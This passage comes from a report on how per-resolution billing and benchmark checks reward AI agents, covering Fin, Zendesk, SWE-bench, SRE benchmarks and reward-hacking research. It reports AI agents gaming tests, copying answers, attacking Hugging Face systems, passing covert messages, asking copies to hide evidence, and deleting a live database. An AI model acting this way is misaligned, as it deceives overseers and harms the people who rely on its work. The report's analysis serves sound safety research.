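| Charges at $0.99 each | $643.50 | $346.50 |
| Share of conversations resolved | 65 percent | 50 percent |

The repair costs Intercom $297 a month in lost charges, or $3,564 a year. If Fin itself had found and removed the cause during one of the conversations, Intercom would have earned $0.99, the same as for the workaround. The share of conversations resolved also falls, because the repair removes the ones that Fin handled best, so a manager who watched only that percentage would think Fin had become worse.

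Fin usually couldn't repair the link anyway, so the more realistic worry is that Intercom has little reason to look for patterns and report them. Fin can take some actions, such as issuing refunds or canceling payments. If it cancels a payment by mistake, the customer could return in a new conversation that Intercom can bill for.

Intercom also has a reason to tell the shop about the fault, since a shop that discovers it has been paying for the same fault for months may cancel its contract. But on these figures, and ignoring the cost of running Fin, Intercom would lose money by keeping quiet only if doing so raised the risk of losing the shop by more than about 46 percentage points. The shop has a much clearer interest in repairing the link, because the repair saves it the fees and keeps its customers.

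### A second model reads the conversation

Besides checking for silence, Intercom's competitor Zendesk uses a language model to read the conversation and judge whether the agent resolved the request, according to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. For basic messaging agents, it does this after 72 hours of inactivity. For advanced agents, the default is two hours after the customer's first message in a chat, or 72 hours after the first message in an email exchange.

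This check can detect when a customer leaves frustrated, at least if the frustration shows in the text. But the model can't check whether the reset link worked. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings pleased its customers with false claims. A model that read only the conversation might have accepted those claims too. A check after two hours may also come before the customer has tried the advice.

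Zendesk counts resolutions per conversation, and treats the same person's conversations over different channels as separate. A customer who gets a wrong answer by chat and the right one by email could therefore count as two resolutions if the chat passes the check. As with Fin, repairing the shop's link would earn the vendor nothing and remove 300 chances to bill.

In May 2026, Zendesk began dividing resolutions into two kinds (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). A "contained" resolution is a request that the agent handled without a human or a follow-up. A "verified" one has additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk said it would bill only for verified resolutions but count both kinds in the resolution rate it reports. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 200 are contained, counting the contained ones raises the reported rate from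 40 to 60 percent, although the agent hasn't changed. A manager who compares agents by the reported rate is therefore using a looser standard than Zendesk uses for billing.

### Whether the price reaches the model

Intercom, not Fin, receives the $0.99. The price can affect Fin's behavior only through what Intercom does in response, such as training the model on resolutions, choosing between versions or rewriting its instructions.

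Charging per resolution clearly affects Intercom. In *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an interview published by the payments company Stripe, Intercom's head of pricing says that the entire company now focuses on raising resolution rates. She doesn't say whether those rates are used to train the model. At Zendesk, developers choose models and adjust prompts using internal tests of speed, cost and quality, according to OpenAI. This is a form of selection, but it doesn't show that billed resolutions determine which models and prompts are chosen.

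If a vendor did train a model on resolutions, what it learned would depend largely on where each training run ended. Suppose each conversation is a separate run, with a reward of 1 for a resolution. The model could learn to help the customer, or to make the customer go away quietly. It wouldn't learn to leave the reset link broken for the sake of next month's fees, or to get it repaired, because rewards from later conversations don't count toward the current run.

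The longer-term incentive could return when the vendor chooses between versions of the agent. If one version persuades a shop to repair the link, while another serves a similar shop and doesn't mention it, the second will have more resolutions and a higher resolution rate. Splitting one shop's customers between the two versions would remove this advantage, since both would lose the easy conversations once the shop repaired the link, but the helpful version still wouldn't get any credit for the repair.

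### Code that passes its tests

Developers commonly score coding agents by running automated tests on their work. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real bug reports from open-source projects and gives the agent each report with the project's code from before the fix. After the agent submits its changes, a program runs the tests that failed because of the bug and tests that already passed. The agent succeeds only if both sets pass.

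An AI agent's fix is judged once, right after the agent finishes. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the tests cover only 2024. A patch that handles 2024 as a special case passes, then fails in 2028. A patch that handles every leap year gets the same score, as does one that also fixes three related bugs nobody has reported yet.

A patch may be counted as correct without fixing even the reported bug. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 7.8 percent of SWE-bench patches were counted as correct although they failed the developers' own test suite. That figure excludes mistakes for which the developers had no test. Models do sometimes exploit tests, but the figure does not show how many of the faulty patches were deliberate.

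An agent can't profit from planting a bug in this benchmark, because the designers chose in advance which bug it must fix, and the older tests may catch new damage. A company that paid an agent for each bug report the agent closed in a live project would lack this protection. The agent could add a bug one week and be paid to fix it the next.

### When a broken service counts as repaired

Other benchmarks test agents on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. They set up a working copy of a service and introduce a fault for the agent to repair. What counts as a repair varies a lot between benchmarks.

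Suppose a setting allows a shop's software too few connections to its database, so orders pile up and set off an alert. Restarting the software clears the alert until traffic builds up again. Raising the limit in the running program gets orders moving, but the next restart restores the old limit from the settings file. Raising the limit in the file solves this, unless the new limit is so high that the shop's traffic overloads the database.

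| Benchmark | When it counts the fault as fixed | A bad repair that might pass |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | Restarting the software |
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | Restarting the software |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Raising the limit until the next restart |
| Incident-Arena | The service handles new traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent changed nothing off-limits | A repair that fails later for a reason these checks don't reproduce |

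*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of customer requests that succeed and checks the state of the underlying programs, so a repair doesn't pass just because the alert has stopped. The check varies with the problem, and some versions might detect that the settings file is still wrong. But according to Fu and colleagues' comparison, SREGym doesn't check a repair again after a wait or a restart.

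After the agent stops work, the Incident-Arena benchmark sends traffic through the service for another three minutes and measures the service's speed and errors. It also restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, and checks that the agent kept to its permissions and damaged no protected data.

Fu and colleagues ran ten combinations of models and supporting software on 20 tasks. Of the 3,000 attempts, 1,948 failed. In 782 of the failures, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared the job finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. These repairs were temporary, whether or not the agent knew it. The other benchmarks wouldn't necessarily have passed all 782, because many attempts failed for more than one reason.

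The later check also catches agents that stop too early. In 1,638 attempts the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 966 of these passed. Some failed because a queue of delayed work was still being processed after a sound repair. More often, the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that the agent still had to clean up. In other attempts the agent spoiled a good repair by making further changes, such as raising the connection limit too far. An agent rewarded when the alert cleared would have had no reason to avoid these mistakes.

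In the repair tasks of all four benchmarks, a fault is already present or on its way, so an agent gets no credit in them for keeping a healthy system free of faults. Some benchmarks also include cases in which the right response is to change nothing. Fu and colleagues report such cases in AIOpsLab, and 195 of the 1,079 cases in ORCA-bench, which tests diagnosis on recorded data, contain no fault. Such cases discourage false alarms, but an agent can pass them without preventing anything.

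Fast repairs can also go unrecorded. If a benchmark checks for problems every ten minutes and an agent fixes one after five, the benchmark may record neither the problem nor the repair. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) avoids this by counting every fault it introduces, even if the symptoms are gone by the next check. It also gives no credit when a system recovers because the benchmark itself removed the fault. But the agent must link the fault to at least one alert, so fixing it before any alert goes off apparently earns no credit.

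These benchmarks can exclude problems an agent creates from its score because their designers have a list of the faults they introduced. If an agent broke a second service and fixed it, the repair wouldn't count. A company dealing with real outages has no such list. This difference will matter more if developers train agents on *SRE-Marathon*'s measures, as the paper suggests, since an agent could then learn to repair faults quickly without ever being rewarded for keeping a service healthy.

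### Credit for what a repair adds

An agent that fails may succeed on a second try without help, so a repair method can look useful merely because it includes a retry. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured this effect. Automatic checks recalculated each agent's stated total from the data it had received and tested whether it had made every required request. If a check failed, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there, with or without advice.

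Retrying alone fixed 16 percent of 55 wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45 percent, but adding the details of the error fixed only 36 percent. After a correction for testing five kinds of advice, only telling the agent which check had failed was clearly better than retrying alone.

Dubey also counted against each method any correct run that it broke. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised success from 52 to 73 percent and broke no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any. That increase of 21 percentage points includes the benefit of retrying. Plain retrying would have added about nine successful runs (16 percent of 55), bringing success to roughly 60 percent if it broke nothing, so about 13 points of the increase would be due to the advice.

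Counting broken runs against a method removes the incentive to create problems in order to fix them. If a method broke ten correct runs and then repaired them, a fee per repair would pay for ten resolutions, but the success rate wouldn't change. This has the same effect as the owner reclaiming the mechanic's repair fee at every breakdown. The overall success rate also credits prevention, because preventing 25 failures raises it as much as repairing 25. The share of failures rescued doesn't credit prevention, since it leaves out runs that never went wrong.

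The tasks were simple and the sample was small. Dubey also wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the original runs, but they raised no false alarms on 64 correct runs collected later.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, define the credit for a repair in a similar way, one action at a time:

net gain = chance of success with the new action − chance of success with the original action

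If the agent would succeed in 40 percent of reruns with its original action and 70 percent with the new one, the repair gets credit for 30 percentage points. The 40 percent is a counterfactual baseline, which is unusually easy to estimate in these experiments because Liao and Liang could rerun the agent from the same step many times. The owner can't rewind the machine to see whether it would have broken down without the service.

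The reruns have to use the agent being repaired. In a simulated household, Liao and Liang chose repairs for a small language model by watching a larger one carry them out. The small model's chance of success was 25 percentage points lower than with repairs chosen from its own reruns. A support vendor would have a more basic difficulty with reruns, because it can restore Fin to an earlier step but can't restore the customer.

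### Waiting ten steps

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an agent as it works, intervenes when something goes wrong, and checks the result at a time that depends on the kind of failure. If the agent has tried an invalid action, the system requests a corrected one and immediately checks whether the environment accepts it. If the agent is stuck in a loop or making unsupported claims, the system gives it advice, and a model without access to the task's final score judges the result over the next ten steps. The system stores the advice for later use only if the agent has stopped making the mistake and resumed useful work.

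Removing this check lowered the average reward on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 0.468 to 0.343, apparently because Sentry then kept lessons from repairs that hadn't worked. The exact delay before judging mattered less. The reward was 0.432 with a delay of three steps and between 0.458 and 0.468 with delays of five to twenty steps.

Even a delayed check gives advice too much credit if the agent would have recovered without it. Ji and colleagues copied 200 agents just before Sentry was due to advise them, and let one copy of each continue without help. Of the advised copies, 60.5 percent recovered, compared with 33.5 percent of the unaided ones, so more than half of the apparent success would probably have happened anyway. The advised copy got a better final score in 74 pairs and a worse one in 25, and the rest tied.

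When the researchers removed the test of whether the agent needed advice, unneeded help lowered its WebShop reward to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned with no help. An agent that avoids mistakes gives Sentry nothing to store, but it keeps its full task score, so it has no reason to make mistakes to get help.

Human reviewers agreed with 81.8 percent of Sentry's judgments about recovery. The same model does the task, detects the failures and judges the repairs, so it may miss the same mistake at all three stages. The ten-step evaluation window is still short, so Sentry can detect whether an agent has stopped repeating itself, but not whether the code it wrote will still work next month.

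## Whether AI agents trained on results exploit these gaps

Some reward schemes let an agent score higher when problems occur, and AI researchers predicted ten years ago that agents might exploit this. Researchers have since caught many models cheating for higher scores, though mostly in other ways.

### A cleaning robot and a racing boat

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that a hypothetical robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might create work for itself. They thought such problems might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct them without much harm. But they expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, and warned that an agent with an easy source of reward wouldn't be inclined to give it up.

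One remedy they suggested was to cap the total reward. Suppose the owner pays the mechanic for at most three repairs a year. A mechanic who wants all three fees only needs to cause breakdowns when fewer than three happen naturally, so he causes about 0.6 a year on average. His yearly gain from sabotage falls from 22.5 to about 1.5. But in about 35 percent of years the machine breaks down a fourth time by itself, and the owner doesn't pay him to repair it.

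OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real agent that did something similar to the imaginary robot. The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. Its developers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

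The game, not the boat, made the targets reappear. The agent was like a mechanic who keeps repairing one machine that repeatedly fails and ignores the rest of the factory. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles came closer to creating a problem, since it had to undo its own progress before it could earn the bonus again.

### Loopholes in 72 simulated institutions

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on results leads language models to find loopholes in social rules. The test, SocioHack, has 72 simulated institutions. The researchers based 32 on real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed. They built another 20 around a list of ten loophole types, and made the last 20 by setting versions of those in fictional worlds.

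Two of the ten types match effects in this report. In a "state-transition exploit", people create problems in order to resolve them. The examples are a hospital that discharges patients too early and soon readmits them, and a poverty program that counts the people it helps, which encourages repeated cycles of relief and relapse. Both are closer to the mechanic making a temporary repair with glue than to him loosening a bolt to cause a new fault. In a "temporal exploit", someone takes the benefits now and leaves the harms for later, like a firm that cuts long-term research to improve its quarterly earnings.

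A language model reads an institution's rules, the scoring system and a list of forbidden strategies, then writes a plan to get a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model translates the plan into actions, estimates their effects and adds up the points. Whenever a plan successfully exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, which the first model sees in the next round.

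A plan that breaks one of the added rules earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns

R = η + q

where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q is the plan's rank among the valid plans of that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that sets a new record therefore earns 2, and an ordinary plan in the middle of the group earns about 1. Although the instructions don't mention loopholes, this procedure favors a model that keeps finding new ones as the old ones close.

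Each method in the table could use 60 plans per institution. The figures are the percentages of known loopholes that the plans found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all 60 plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Prompt repeatedly, listing the forbidden strategies | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combine and alter the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
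| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning did best, and about 91 percent of its strategies matched a loophole that regulators had closed. Four other models trained the same way found between 46 and 52 percent of the loopholes. But the untrained model had already found almost 54 percent by writing 60 plans, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The model may also have already read about some of these loopholes, since they were public.

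On the invented institutions and fictional worlds, training didn't beat the best simpler search. A model trained on the real regulations did better on these two sets, and its best version found over 15 percentage points more than the models trained directly on them. This suggests it had learned something general about finding loopholes, although picking the best of several versions inflates the result.

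The study doesn't show whether models learn to manufacture problems. The list of loophole types shaped only the invented institutions and their fictional copies, so the 61 percent comes from institutions that weren't built around the list. The 20 invented institutions contain 26 examples of the ten types, fewer than three per type on average, and Liu and colleagues don't report results for each type.

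The model also only wrote plans and never carried them out. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets mentioned tricks matching nine of the ten loopholes in that institution. In 93 of 100 cases, human reviewers agreed with the model that matched plans to loopholes, so the matching seems sound. But writing down nine tricks is much easier than making one of them work. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real damage.

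### Twenty times the penalty

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of loopholes found. This seems to count against the skeptic's argument that a large enough penalty deters sabotage.

This may be partly because a plan that obeys the letter of the rules rarely triggers a penalty, so even making the penalty twenty times larger adds little to the expected penalty.

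The reward formula may explain more of the result, because it uses a plan's rank rather than its score. Suppose one plan gains 300 points but loses 100 for a suspended account, leaving 200, and another gains 50 with no penalty. If the penalty is five times as large, the first plan scores −200 and falls behind the second. At twenty times, it scores −1,700, but its reward stays the same because it was already behind. It still earns at least 0.5 for being valid. A mechanic who had to pay the fine himself would notice the difference between 500 and 2,000, so the experiment is a poor guide to how fines would affect him.

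The results on closing loopholes one at a time are more useful. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the institutions. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes, and its later plans often used the same trick in more compliant-sounding language. Similarly, a mechanic who is forbidden to loosen bolts may keep doing it and bill the owner for "bolt adjustment".

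### Models that cheat on their tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how leading models cheated on programming and research tasks. Some altered the tests or the scoring program, and others found the expected answer and copied it. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program. On one task in that set, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

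The model often seemed able to detect that its behavior went against the user's intention. After it proposed one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted.

Asking the model not to cheat made little difference in a METR test that ran one task 20 times with each of several sets of instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports the results. The model tried to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, 80 percent when told not to cheat, 95 percent when told to use the methods the task's designer intended, and 70 percent when told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. The difference between 80 and 70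 percent is only two runs, so it could easily be chance.

A year later, cheating made it hard for METR (2026) to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
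| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measure. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

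What counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. NIST uses this standard because a test that a model can pass in an unintended way may not measure what it was supposed to. It cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which found that models were looking up answers online. Blocking one website that hosted many of the tests lowered their performance by about 15 percent. NIST also says that cheating makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. A buyer who chose by score alone would then tend to choose a model that cheats.

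Rogero argues that models now cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that they may escalate when developers block the easy ones. In the most serious case in the review, from July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. But the evidence on whether stronger models cheat more often is mixed. Two of the studies Rogero cites found that they generally do, except for one company's models in each study, while a third found the opposite.

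Almost all of this cheating produces a false record, such as a passed test for a program that doesn't work. If a model sabotaged something and then actually repaired it, the record of the repair would be true. The findings show that models will often pursue a score against the user's wishes, which makes it more plausible that they would create problems in order to fix them, but they don't show that any model has done so.

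The shopping chatbot provides more direct evidence that agents exploit the timing of a check, because it learned to make false claims when it was trained on immediate ratings.

### What a model learns besides the trick

A model that learns to cheat in training may also behave worse elsewhere. Rogero summarizes a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic in which learning to reward hack sharply increased other unwanted behavior, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

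This finding matters for a repair agent because training may encourage sabotage without directly rewarding it. An agent that learned to fool its tests could become more willing to damage things in general. But the sabotage in Anthropic's study wasn't a way to earn credit for a repair, so it isn't a manufactured problem in the sense used here.

In the same study, telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. The model then learned to cheat while following instructions, and the habit spread less to other behavior. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works and that later research found gaps in it. It also wouldn't stop the original exploit from earning reward. A repair agent trained this way could still learn to break machines if that earned it more in fees.

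The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers another explanation for why models cheat, though its author calls it speculative. In many training tasks, there is no user the model could tell that it is stuck. If only a passing solution earns a reward, a model that says "I can't do this" gets nothing, and training favors whatever keeps the attempt going. Even if designers reward models for saying they are stuck on short tasks, a model may still learn that it should never give up after hours of work.

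The same reasoning applies to a repair agent trained only on broken machines. It has never been rewarded for reporting that a machine works, so it might start replacing parts in a working machine, which could cause that machine's first fault. Including working machines in training and rewarding the agent for leaving them alone would address this, much as the benchmarks with no fault to repair discourage false alarms.

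### Agents that break things

None of these accounts describes an AI agent that deliberately broke something to get credit for repairing it. Such a case could still appear in a system card (the report a company publishes about a new model) or an incident report. The tests behind most of the evidence are also unlikely to reveal one, because they don't reward extra repairs.

To call a case deliberate, an investigator would need evidence that the agent, before causing the fault, expected to gain from repairing it. A log in which the agent planned both steps would be strong evidence. A fault followed by a repair isn't enough, because a careless agent can produce the same sequence.

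Several reports describe careless damage. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a language model that changed a single command while moving code between files, which turned an error-logging step into an endless loop and crashed the system. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a coding agent that tried to fix a login problem in a test system by deleting stored data. The data belonged to a live database of the company PocketOS, and the backups were lost with it. People at PocketOS had to start rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails, so the agent earned no credit for a rescue.

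It can be hard to tell whether AI caused a failure. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents at Amazon named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that a user error unrelated to AI had caused it.

Careless damage can still be profitable for whoever charges to repair it. Suppose customers report 1,000 bugs a month, a vendor's agent repairs them for a fee of 1 each, and 5 percent of its repairs cause a new bug that customers also report. Repairing those bugs causes a few more, so the vendor earns 1,000 / (1 − 0.05), or about 1,053 fees. A more careful version that causes a new bug in only 1 percent of repairs earns about 1,010. If the vendor keeps whichever version closes more reports, it will keep the careless one, even though both versions cause bugs only by accident.

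One training method creates problems by design. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes training in which an agent earns a reward if all the tests pass after it repairs bugs planted in working code. When a repair fails, the damaged code can become a new and harder exercise. Failed repairs therefore create more work for the agent, but only as practice on a copy of the code that nobody depends on. Still, the method gives developers a reason to build systems that are good at both breaking and repairing software.

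### How agents differ from a mechanic

METR compared the models it tested with people who had done the same tasks and could earn more money for higher scores. It knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Even so, the contrast suggests that the low rate of sabotage among human mechanics is a poor guide to how AI agents will behave.

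An agent can retry more easily than a person can. A trick that works once in a hundred attempts is of little use to a mechanic who loses his job after the first failure, but an agent that can make a hundred attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The agent also has no career to lose, so the threat of dismissal may not deter it.

Copies of a model may share the same habits. If each of 1,000 machines has its own mechanic, and one mechanic in 1,000 is a saboteur, then on average one machine is sabotaged. If a single model looks after all 1,000 machines and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has learned sabotage, the average is still one machine, but all 1,000 could fail together.

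A habit is also easier to discover when many copies share it. If 1,000 copies each break one machine and the owner has a 1 percent chance of detecting each act, the chance that every act goes unnoticed is less than 1 in 20,000. Catching one copy gives the developer a reason to stop them all, whereas catching a human saboteur stops only that person.

This advantage depends on somebody reading the logs. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages and later with administrator privileges. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It then removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

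Reading the logs also misses cases. METR looked for cheating by an earlier model in two ways. It picked out suspiciously high scores, and it had another model read the runs. The first method found three real cases and the second found four, with two in common. If the methods were independent, the usual estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. These numbers are tiny, and cases subtle enough to escape one method may well escape the other too.

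Penalizing an agent for misbehavior found in its logs can make the logs less useful. METR warns that if training penalizes the cheating a monitor catches, models may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it is somewhat reassured that the model's misbehavior was so easy to see, and that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR suggests using a detected exploit to repair the scoring system instead of penalizing the model. For example, if an agent broke machines because it earned a fee for each repair, its developer would change the fee.
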